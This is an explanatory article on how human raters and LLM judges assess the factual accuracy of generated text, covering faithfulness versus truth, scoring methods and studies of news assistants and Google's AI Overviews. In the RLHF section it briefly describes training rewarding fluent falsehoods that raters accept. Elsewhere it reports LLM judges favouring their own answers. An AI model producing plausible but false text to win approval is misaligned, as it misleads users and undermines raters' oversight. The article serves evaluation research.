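# How human raters judge the factual accuracy of generated text

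## What a human rater is asked to decide

Human raters, whom many papers call annotators, read text that a language model wrote and decide whether it is factually accurate. They follow written instructions and usually judge one piece at a time, which may be a whole answer, a sentence, or a claim (a single statement that someone can check on its own). Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to train them. Researchers also use the verdicts to test LLM judges, which are language models that rate text in place of a person.

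The question "Is this correct?" can refer to either factual correctness or faithfulness. A claim is factually correct if it agrees with the facts, and faithful if a specified source supports it, whether or not that source is right. A rater who checks one when the instructions ask for the other will give wrong verdicts even on clear sentences.

### From answer to score

Suppose someone asks a model for a few facts about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model writes four sentences:

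> The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. Its main span was the longest of any suspension bridge until 1981. Its paint colour is International Orange. Joseph Strauss, the chief engineer, thought of his mother as the first cars crossed.

The rater also gets a short passage about the bridge. It gives the opening year, names Strauss as chief engineer, and says the bridge lost the span record in 1964, when a longer one opened in New York. (The answer and the passage are invented for illustration, but the bridge and its dates are real.) The answer's opening year is correct and appears in the passage, while its claim about the span record is false. The colour is also correct, but the passage doesn't mention it. The sentence about Strauss reports a private thought that no record is likely to confirm or rule out.

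How the rater handles this depends on the instructions. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), raters checked generated sentences against a text by a human writer. They had to read that text in full, then answer "Factual?" with yes or no, ignoring style and grammar and using no outside knowledge. An added generalisation counted as an error, so if the source described one man fainting after a vaccination, the correct answer for "People fainted" was no. Under rules like these, only the bridge's opening year passes. The colour fails because the passage doesn't mention it, even if it is true. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) set a similar rule for answers to veterinary questions. Their raters decided whether each claim was supported by the cited excerpts, or could at least be reasonably inferred from them, regardless of whether it was true.

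Other studies have raters look for evidence themselves. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and let raters research each one online. Raters could choose "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed", "Doesn't require attribution" or "Can't confidently assess". Under these rules, the sentence about the paint colour would be rated "Accurate", since a quick search confirms it, and the sentence about Strauss would probably be rated "Unsupported". The researchers counted "Unsupported", "Disputed" and "Doesn't require attribution" as "Inaccurate" when scoring, so the bridge answer would score two sentences out of four, or 50%. It would score 25% under the source-only rules, even if no rater made a mistake.

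Studies usually combine the verdicts of several raters. Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people and collected an average of 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. They took the most common verdict for each sentence and counted ties as "Inaccurate". Single ratings matched the right answer 75.1% of the time, and the combined verdicts matched it 80.6% of the time. If five raters each had a 75% chance of being right and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The most likely reason for the gap is that some sentences are hard for nearly everyone, so many raters get the same sentences wrong and voting cannot correct them.

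Other researchers combine verdicts differently. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had two raters label each sentence and a third settle disagreements. Kartáč and colleagues collected three verdicts per claim. In a second task, their raters scored how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong. The researchers fitted a statistical model to those scores to account for some raters being stricter than others.

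### The four outcomes of a yes/no verdict

To judge whether a rater was right, researchers need a reference label, which is the verdict they treat as correct for that item. Jain and colleagues got theirs from a separate group of high-quality human raters, so their standard was also a human judgement. Comparing a yes/no verdict with the reference label gives four possible outcomes.

| | Rater accepts the item | Rater flags the item as false |
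|---|---|---|
| **Item is correct** | Confirmed | False alarm |
| **Item is false** | Missed | Detected |

Each row gives a rate. The confirmation rate is the share of correct items that the rater accepts, or confirmed items divided by the sum of confirmed items and false alarms. The detection rate is the share of false items that the rater flags, or detected items divided by the sum of detected and missed items. The false-alarm rate is one minus the confirmation rate. When raters can search freely to check the bridge answer, accepting the 1981 date counts as a miss and flagging the paint colour counts as a false alarm.

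Plain accuracy pools the two rows and can hide a large difference between them. A table in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, shows how. Two of its authors rated GPT-4o's answers against official ones, and an LLM judge rated the same answers. Taking the human verdicts as reference labels:

- 61.2% of all answers were correct and the judge accepted them
- 10.8% were correct and the judge rejected them
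- 27.1% were incorrect and the judge rejected them
- 0.9% were incorrect and the judge accepted them

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge's detection rate was about 97% and its confirmation rate was 85%. Nearly all of its disagreements with the humans were false alarms, some on answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

### Who the raters are and what their verdicts are for

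Crowd workers are the cheapest raters and the easiest to find. Jain and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and screened them for general competence but did not test their skill at checking facts. Companies also employ trained staff who rate under one set of guidelines for months at a time. University researchers often use students. Hirsch and colleagues chose graduate students who had used research tools of the kind being tested, and gave them an orientation session and practice tasks before the rating began. Some researchers rate the text themselves. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that domain experts are the most common group among recent language-technology papers that describe their raters.

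Experts cost more, and researchers ask more of them. Kartáč and colleagues used veterinary students, recent graduates and practitioners with at least three years' experience, and had at least one practitioner judge every claim. They used a pilot round to screen raters and fix unclear guidelines. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, matched raters to material more closely. They recruited PhD students with a first-author publication in the field, had each propose six research questions, and let them choose the three resulting reports they felt surest about. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the work took more than 400 hours.

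For news, the experts are journalists. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), staff of 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed whether each answer was accurate, was properly sourced, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. They found a major accuracy problem in 20% of the answers and a significant problem of some kind in 45%.

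The broadcasters wanted to compare products, which is the most familiar use of human verdicts. Arena, a company that ranks models, runs a looser comparison without instructions. It shows users two answers side by side and lets them vote for the one they prefer. Few voters check every date. In a July 2026 post, *Factuality in the Arena*, the company acknowledged that votes may miss errors because checking facts by hand is slow. It added an optional ranking that combines votes with an automated factuality score, and found that the two were only weakly correlated, so a vote for an answer is poor evidence that the answer is true.

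Ratings have their widest effect when they are used for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect ratings, fit a second model to predict what raters will approve, and then adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. If raters regularly accept fluent falsehoods like the 1981 date, training rewards the model for producing more of them. Jain and colleagues give this as a reason to care about rater accuracy, because unreliable feedback can reward text that only looks good.

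The third use, testing LLM judges, is growing. An automated judge scores models on the image questions in Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues' *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a Google benchmark. To test this judge, human raters first went through sample answers sentence by sentence and marked contradictions. Compared with their labels, the judge flagged 78% of the items with a contradiction (its detection rate, in the table's terms) and accepted 82% of those without one (its confirmation rate).

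### Why people still judge when models can

Greater accuracy is no longer a reason to prefer human raters to AI ones. Jain and colleagues' AI rater, which searched the web and took the majority verdict from repeated attempts, matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for combined human verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people who checked claims to validate an LLM grader agreed with it on 75% of them. When OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly spot more errors than the people did.

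Still, people and models fail on different items. Jain and colleagues selected the 280 sentences on which their AI rater had the lowest confidence. The AI scored 60.5% on these, and the human majority scored 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%. These results are from 2025, and better models may since have narrowed the human lead on hard sentences. The method works as long as people are still more accurate on some sentences and the AI's confidence can be used to identify them.

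Agreement among several LLM judges can mislead when it replaces a human check. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three people rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the LLM judges reached 0.41 among themselves and the people only 0.09. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at between 0.16 and 0.33, so the pattern the judges shared was different from the human one. The evidence is limited, because people who agree so little with each other are a shaky standard, and comprehensiveness is vaguer than accuracy.

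Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. That finding is about choosing between whole answers, and the bias may matter less when a judge checks single claims against evidence. But a developer who uses one model to grade models from the same family can't detect the bias without an outside verdict for comparison.

### Long reports with citations

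Raters now often have to judge text much longer than a few sentences. Deep research systems, for example, search the web and write long reports with citations. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that one report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that checking a single hard one can take hours. Jain and colleagues' raters got through about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, a 300-sentence report would take one person about twelve hours, or a panel of five about sixty hours in total.

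Finding the right rater is also hard. In the same pilot, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a report about systems that look up documents before answering, though outsiders would group the two topics together. Adding a second rater helped less than expected, because people slightly outside their field tended to defer to the first. Raters also paid less attention as the reports went on. Even with reports matched to their specialties, Huang and colleagues' experts, working unaided, correctly judged only 60.8% of a set of claims with known answers.

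Citations tell the rater where to look for support, but the rater has to check them too. Hirsch and colleagues compare systems that write cited reports to a game of telephone: one component searches, another summarises, another takes notes, and a last one assembles the report, and both the content and its citations can go wrong at each handover. They traced the errors in final reports from one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and attributed 84.7% of them to the assembling component. About 31% of that component's errors were hallucinations, defined in this study as statements that its input did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a sentence that had lost its reference or kept only some of the references it needed. An LLM did this tracing, and its labels matched those of human raters on 76% of a test sample. A rater may therefore see a true sentence that has support somewhere but cites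 the wrong page. Other sentences carry no citation because the model drew them from several documents, and a cited source may itself be outdated or disputed.

Human raters check only a sample of the generated text. Kartáč and colleagues drew three random passages from each of 402 veterinary answers and dropped those with invalid citations. The remaining passages contained 4,068 claims, and three raters judged each claim, giving more than 12,000 verdicts. Huang and colleagues sampled 40 claims per report, favouring those that were most important and seemed most likely to be wrong.

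## True, supported by a source, or impossible to check

Raters can be asked three separate questions about a claim: whether it is true, whether a given source supports it, and whether there is enough evidence to decide. In the bridge example, the paint colour is correct but missing from the passage, and probably nobody can establish what Strauss was thinking. Many papers use the word "hallucination" for false, unsupported and uncheckable claims alike, so two studies can report the same hallucination rate while counting different kinds of claim. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common standard. Only seven papers checked text against outside knowledge, eleven left it unclear which source the raters used, and five didn't define hallucination.

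### Two criteria for the same answer

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the two main standards. The paper deals with question answering, where each test question has a short reference answer, such as "1937". In the formulas, simplified here in notation, $a$ is the model's answer, $R$ is the reference and $c$ is a single claim in the answer. $R \models c$ means the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, $R \not\models c$ means it does not, and $R \models \neg c$ means it contradicts the claim. In both formulas, $y$ is 1 if the answer counts as a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't.

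The faithfulness criterion flags an answer if any claim in it lacks support in the reference:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad R \not\models c \ \text{ for some claim } c \text{ in } a$$

The factual-correctness criterion flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. Here $S(c)$ means that the claim states something specific, such as a date or a name, and $T(c)$ means that raters judge it true:

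$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ \big(S(c) \text{ and not } T(c)\big) \ \text{ for some claim } c \text{ in } a$$

Suppose the question is when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the reference is "1937". The four standard cases come out as follows.

| Case | Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "In 1937." | 0 | 0 |
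| Correct answer, false added detail | "In 1937. Its span was the longest until 1981." | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | "In 1933." | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, true added detail | "In 1937. It is painted International Orange." | 1 | 0 |

The criteria differ only on the last answer. Raters applying the faithfulness criterion would flag it because the reference doesn't mention paint, while raters applying the factual criterion would check whether the colour is right.

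Both criteria apply to the whole answer, so a false detail counts even if it follows a correct date. Neither measures helpfulness. "I am not sure" scores 0 under Valjakka and colleagues' factual rules because it asserts nothing false.

There is no third value for a claim that nobody can settle. Suppose the answer added that the first car across carried four people, and no record confirmed or refuted it. The claim gets a flag under the faithfulness criterion. The factual formula seems to require a flag too, since no rater has judged the claim true, but the written instructions require one only when a rater judges a specific claim false. Instructions need to cover this case, ideally with a separate verdict. Jain and colleagues' raters could choose "Unsupported", which describes the evidence, or "Can't confidently assess", which describes the rater's own position.

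### How the choice of criterion changes the labels

To find out how much the choice matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public test sets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one place), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open-weight models each answered every question, which gave 900 question-answer pairs.

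One rater labelled all 900 pairs for factual correctness, first comparing each answer with the reference and consulting outside sources such as Wikipedia only when the reference wasn't enough to check a specific claim. A second rater independently labelled 300 of the pairs and gave the same verdict on 271 (90.3%). Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.808. Agreement was lowest on the misconception questions, at 85.9%. These results suggest that different people can apply the factual criterion similarly, at least for short answers.

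Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers, first with instructions based on the faithfulness criterion and then with instructions based on the factual one. The second set stated that a detail missing from the reference is not the same as a detail the reference contradicts. By the first rater's labels, 499 answers were correct and 401 contained a hallucination. Pooling the published error counts for the three answering models gives these rates for four of the judges:

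| LLM judge | False-alarm rate, faithfulness | False-alarm rate, factual | Detection rate, faithfulness | Detection rate, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 99% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 96% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 89% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 73% | 35% |

With the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged three quarters of the correct answers as hallucinations, because those instructions defined any unsupported claim as one. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer with the same instructions, so its labels were already close to the factual standard. This difference between two leading models suggests that even strong judges need the criterion specified.

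The factual instructions also lowered detection. A judge that flags nearly every addition catches most of the false ones, but it misses some of them when it becomes more selective. Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the four, lost more than half of its detections. A plausible reason is that judging an added detail takes knowledge that a short reference doesn't supply and a small model may lack.

The factual instructions were also longer and more structured, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini. Giving the faithfulness instructions the same structure did not detectably improve the results, and a short version of the factual instructions worked as well as the long one. In another test, they kept the faithfulness instructions but removed the added details from the answers. The false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true additions caused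 many of the false alarms, but not all.

The main comparison uses one rater's labels, even where the second rater disagreed. It counts errors only against the factual standard. If the human raters had labelled for faithfulness, many of the judges' "false alarms" would have been correct. The gap is probably wider than it would be with a full article as the reference, because a longer text supports more of what an answer might add.

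### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Summarisation researchers had faced the same problem earlier, with whole articles as sources. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) divided unsupported content into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add something that the source doesn't contain and that a reader can't infer from it.

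One example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A summary that called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but not that he had held it. Another summary contained two extrinsic hallucinations, a true one that dated the election to 2016 and a false one that called the candidate "Zac Goldwin".

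Three raters marked hallucinations, or passages that the article didn't support, in 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems wrote most of the summaries, and journalists wrote the rest. All three raters found at least one word of the same kind of hallucination in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, compared with 73.1% for the best system. The journalists' summaries were the articles' introductory sentences, which often contained facts that the rest of the text didn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed these summaries were factual and did not check them.

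Raters checked whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were factual, and could use Wikipedia and Google to do so. The best system added outside information to 64.1% of its summaries, but only about a tenth of those were judged factual by all three raters. Current models have absorbed far more knowledge than those of 2020, so that proportion is a poor guide to their output.

Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions when they made for a better summary, but noted that researchers disagreed. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that they could improve a summary. Raters can handle this by recording support and truth separately. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) partly does this. It has separate labels for factual and non-factual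 hallucinations, but only one label for intrinsic hallucinations, which can also be true. For example, if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, "President Obama" is correct but not supported by the article.

Researchers also draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic in different places. Valjakka and colleagues treat a contradiction of the source as the standard intrinsic case, and an addition the source doesn't address as extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because its parts come from the article. The article names Boris Johnson as the current mayor but doesn't rule out that Khan held the office earlier. Under a contradiction test the phrase would therefore be extrinsic, so two careful raters trained on different papers would label it differently.

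### Fabrication, distortion and honest error

"Zac Goldwin" is fabricated content, meaning an invented detail. The phrase about Khan is a distortion, because the man and the office are real but the text connects them wrongly. Distortions can also change a number or turn a possibility into a certainty. Extrinsic hallucination differs from fabrication because an extrinsic detail may be true, like the year 2016, or may be a real fact attached to the wrong thing.

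An honest error is harder to define for generated text than for people. In people, it means a false statement made in good faith, but a rater cannot observe intentions in a paragraph. A rater can sometimes establish that the evidence itself was wrong. If a passage gave the bridge's opening year as 1936 and the model repeated it, the claim would be false but faithful to the passage. A model can also repeat a widespread misconception, and the TruthfulQA questions are designed to elicit such answers.

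Distortions of a source, errors repeated from a source, and fabrications all count as false content under the factual criterion. Raters can find a distortion by comparing the text closely with its source, but they need a second source to find an error that came from the first. To identify a fabrication, they must establish that something doesn't exist. A failed search is weaker evidence of that for an obscure reference than for a member of parliament, whose name would appear in public records.

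### The attribution test

A faithfulness rating also requires the rater to understand the sentence. A rater can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduces a two-step test based on this requirement, called Attributable to Identified Sources.

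In the first step, raters see the generated text and any earlier conversation, but not the source. They decide whether they can understand all the information in the text. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source, because readers who can see it tend to fill in gaps in the text without noticing. In their example, a user has asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. Given that question, the reply means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released."

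In the second step, raters see the source and put the reply's full meaning into the frame "According to the source, …". The reply passes if they can affirm the resulting sentence. Here the source gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age at the time, but raters can calculate it from the two dates, so the reply passes. A reply fails if any detail in it is unsupported.

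Some inferences rely on knowledge that raters may not share. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a generated sentence that gives the total running time of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the sentence refers to the cinema versions.

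The two steps also produce two scores, and reporting only one can mislead readers. On a sample of 200 conversational questions, raters could understand 43.0% of the answers from one small model and judged 82.6% of those to be supported. So only about 36% of all its answers passed both steps.

Five raters judged each item in that study. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) used three raters per item and required two votes to label it "attributable". Raters could flag a corrupted item instead of voting, and the researchers kept any item with at least two ratings. If one rater flagged an item, both of the others had to vote "attributable" for it to pass.

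The test deliberately does not check whether a statement is true. "According to this page, the bridge opened in 1936" is correct if the page gives that year, even if the bridge opened in 1937. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure, so a high attribution score does not show that the text is accurate unless its sources are accurate too.

### Why "unsupported" is not "false" in Google's AI summaries

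Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above some search results, show what this means in practice. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. An LLM split the summaries into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the pages that the summaries cited. It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported, or about one in nine. Xu and colleagues divide these into three groups:

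| Label | Share of all claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted: no cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| Incorrect: a cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| Ambiguous: cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page gives 2023) |

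The largest group consists of claims that the cited pages don't address. The claim that AXS sold the tickets, for example, may well be true. The study didn't check, because it tested whether a reader could confirm the claim from the links provided.

Some of the missing support may also come from gaps in the data. The researchers did not collect cited pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites. If every unsupported claim in the summaries that cited such pages had support there, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is a generous assumption, so the real figure probably lies between the two, apart from other measurement errors. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims matched their sources, largely because forecast pages had changed by the time the crawler saved them, so a temperature that was right when Google displayed it looked like an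 error.

Two human raters checked 100 of the LLM's verdicts, 20 from each of its five labels. After the raters settled their disagreements with each other, their labels matched the LLM's on 98. The test is good evidence that the LLM compared claims with the saved text accurately. It couldn't detect support on a page nobody had saved, or in a version that had since disappeared.

The "Incorrect" label means only that a summary conflicts with a cited page, and the page might be wrong. For the same reason, the 89.0% of claims that were supported are not necessarily true.

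The AI company Oumi measured both correctness and source support in a test for the New York Times. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of 1,609 summaries answered the question correctly. Of all the summaries, 39% were correct and fully supported by their citations, while 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. "Correct" here describes only the answer to the question, so any other claims in a summary could be true or false.

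Oumi found about a third of all claims unsupported, three times the share in Xu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different questions and different models to check the claims. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google had marked in each cited page, while Xu and colleagues used the full text. Support that appeared outside the marked passages would therefore count only in Xu and colleagues' study.

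The Decoder reported Google's response that the Oumi study has "serious holes". According to Webb, the company objected that the test questions don't resemble ordinary searches and that some of their reference answers are wrong. Such errors would distort the 91% figure but not the share of claims supported by a source, since checking citations doesn't require reference answers.

Truth and support can move in opposite directions. Oumi ran the same 158 questions with an older and a newer Gemini model. The share of summaries that were correct rose from 89% with the older model to 94% with the newer one, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small, but a rater who recorded only one of these properties would have missed the opposite change in the other.

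### Hard cases

Facts that change over time need a date. "The Golden Gate Bridge has the longest suspension span in the world" was true in 1950 and is false now. Rashkin and colleagues include the time of the statement in their definition, so that a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" has a fixed meaning. A rater who checks an old answer today should judge it as of the date the model wrote it, unless the instructions specify another date. An answer that was already out of date when the model wrote it was false, even if a good source had once supported it.

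A true statement can also mislead. Suppose a user asks which suspension bridge has the longest span, and the model replies, "The Golden Gate Bridge held the record when it opened." This is true, but many readers would conclude that the bridge still holds the record. A rater who takes each claim literally will accept the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues' raters would have to reject it if the source mentioned the later record, because their instructions count misleading wording and missing context as failures of attribution. The stricter rule catches more harmful text, but raters have to guess what a reader would infer, and they are likely to disagree more often.

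Whether a rounded figure is accurate depends on how exact it appears to be. If the source gives 558 minutes for the film trilogy, "about nine hours" is a fair summary, while "540 minutes" looks exact and is wrong. Xu and colleagues label a claim "Vague" if the source supports it only in broader or less specific terms, and they count it as supported. Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to reject output that changes even slight details. A rater following that rule might reject "nine hours" without the "about", so instructions for texts with many figures should state how much rounding is acceptable.

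When the source is wrong, a claim that repeats its error passes a faithfulness check and fails a factual one. A true claim that contradicts the source can fail both. If the reference says the bridge's span record ended in 1981 and the model correctly answers 1964, the answer fails the faithfulness criterion. It also fails under the factual formula, which counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination. Raters who work under such rules need a way to report a bad reference, because otherwise they have to mark a true answer as false.

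Opinions can't be true or false in the way factual claims can. "It is the most beautiful bridge in America" contains no specific fact to check, so it passes the factual criterion, but it fails the faithfulness criterion if the source doesn't express the same view. Jain and colleagues' label "Doesn't require attribution" fits such a sentence, though the label counted against the answer's score. "Most architects consider it the most beautiful bridge in America", however, is a factual claim about architects, and a rater should ask for a survey to support it.

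## Judging whole answers, single claims or marked errors

Besides knowing whether to check truth or support, raters need to know how much text each judgment covers. They can give one rating to a whole answer, judge each claim separately, or mark the exact words that are wrong. The same answer can score 0 under one method and 90% under another, even when the raters agree about every fact.

### One false claim in ten

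Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and a model replies with ten claims, nine of them true. One claim gives the year, and the others describe the bridge's colour, engineer, traffic lanes and so on. If a single false claim fails the whole answer, the score is 0. If the score is the share of claims that are true, it is 90%. A rater who marks errors reports one error.

None of these results depends on which claim is false. A model that gives 1936 as the opening year has got the user's question wrong. A model that gives the right year but says the bridge has eight lanes, when it has six, has made a slip that few users would care about. Weighting the claims separates the two cases. If $w_i$ is the weight of claim $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the weighted score is

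$$\frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the claim that answers the question has a weight of 5 and each of the other nine has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 14.

| Scoring method | Wrong opening year | Wrong number of lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, failed by any false claim | 0% | 0% |
| Share of claims that are true | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted share | 9/14 = 64% | 13/14 = 93% |
| Errors marked | 1 | 1 |

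The weight of 5 is arbitrary. A weight of 9 would give 50% and 94%. Researchers can avoid choosing a weight by reporting two rates, one for claims that answer the question and one for the rest.

The methods can also give different results across a set of answers. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false, the share of true claims is 95% however the errors are spread. But 95 answers pass the strict whole-answer test if the false claims fill five answers, and only 50 pass if they are spread one each over 50 answers. A claim score alone therefore can't distinguish a model that occasionally gives a badly wrong answer from one that often makes small errors.

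Longer answers are less likely to pass the strict test, but padding can raise their share of true claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims passes the strict test 77% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time. Adding ten safe, true statements about the bridge would raise the example's share of true claims from 90% to 95% without correcting the error.

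### Whole answers: journalists and AI assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of how AI assistants handle news, used whole answers as the unit of judgement. The project team chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters each put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Most of the broadcasters translated them first. They asked each question in a new chat and told the assistant to use their own reporting where possible. They then saved the answers and links, hid the assistants' names, and gave the answers to their journalists to rate. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

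The journalists rated answers on factual accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. They also rated whether direct quotes were accurate and whether the answer added opinions and attributed them to the broadcaster.

The possible ratings were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". For factual accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could materially mislead one. Journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it. Raters decide how much weight to give each error. They would probably choose "some issues" for a wrong number of lanes and "significant issues" for a wrong opening year.

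In the published counts for factual accuracy alone, raters found no issues in 1,364 answers (50%), some issues in 840 (31%) and significant issues in 464 (17%), and chose "don't know" for 41. The study's headline accuracy figure of 20% also includes misquotations. Counting minor issues raises the share of answers with a problem of any kind from 45% to 81%.

Combining the criteria can also reverse a ranking. The table gives the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues.

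| Assistant | Factual accuracy | Sourcing | Any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 30% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, at 76%, yet its answers had the fewest significant factual problems. Its lead over Perplexity on facts is small enough to be chance. The 76% came mostly from sourcing faults, such as missing links or links to pages that didn't contain the information. The share of Gemini's answers with serious falsehoods was much lower.

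Staff at each broadcaster then reviewed every "significant" rating to check that the journalist had given clear evidence and used the right category, and the central team checked the data again. This procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors, because an answer whose error the journalist had overlooked would have had no "significant" rating to review. The published counts contain one rating per answer, so missed errors couldn't be found by comparing journalists' ratings either. However, the journalists may have rated strictly, because they worked for organisations that accuse AI companies of using their content without permission. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism among products but not strictness towards all of them.

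Raters who judge the whole answer can catch faults that no single sentence contains. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as reporting. The journalist rating the answer objected that it lacked context and that presenting satire as fact could damage the broadcaster's reputation. A rater who compared each sentence with a transcript of the segment would have found an altered quotation but might have accepted much of the rest. However, a rating of the whole answer doesn't show where the error is, so the journalists had to describe each significant problem in a separate comment.

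For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and rated repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They compared these with the charity's own benchmark answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated rules as current or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Raters need several answers to judge consistency, because they cannot tell from one correct reply whether the chatbot got the same question wrong on another day.

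### Single claims: from FActScore to JSFactCheckBench

The best-known method of scoring by claim is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies written by language models. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give its definition. A language model first splits the text $y$ into a list $A_y$ of "atomic facts", which are short sentences with one piece of information each. A checker then compares each one with a knowledge source $C$, for which Min and colleagues used Wikipedia. The score is the share of atomic facts that the source supports:

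$$\mathrm{FActScore}(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

The formula ignores omissions, so a biography consisting of only one correct birth date would score 100%. A true detail missing from Wikipedia lowers the score. The formula weights every fact equally and contains no date.

JSFactCheckBench, a recent Japanese test set, deals with several of these gaps. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built it to test automatic checkers, but its labels come from people. They took 85 questions based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and one answer falsely said that it normally costs money.

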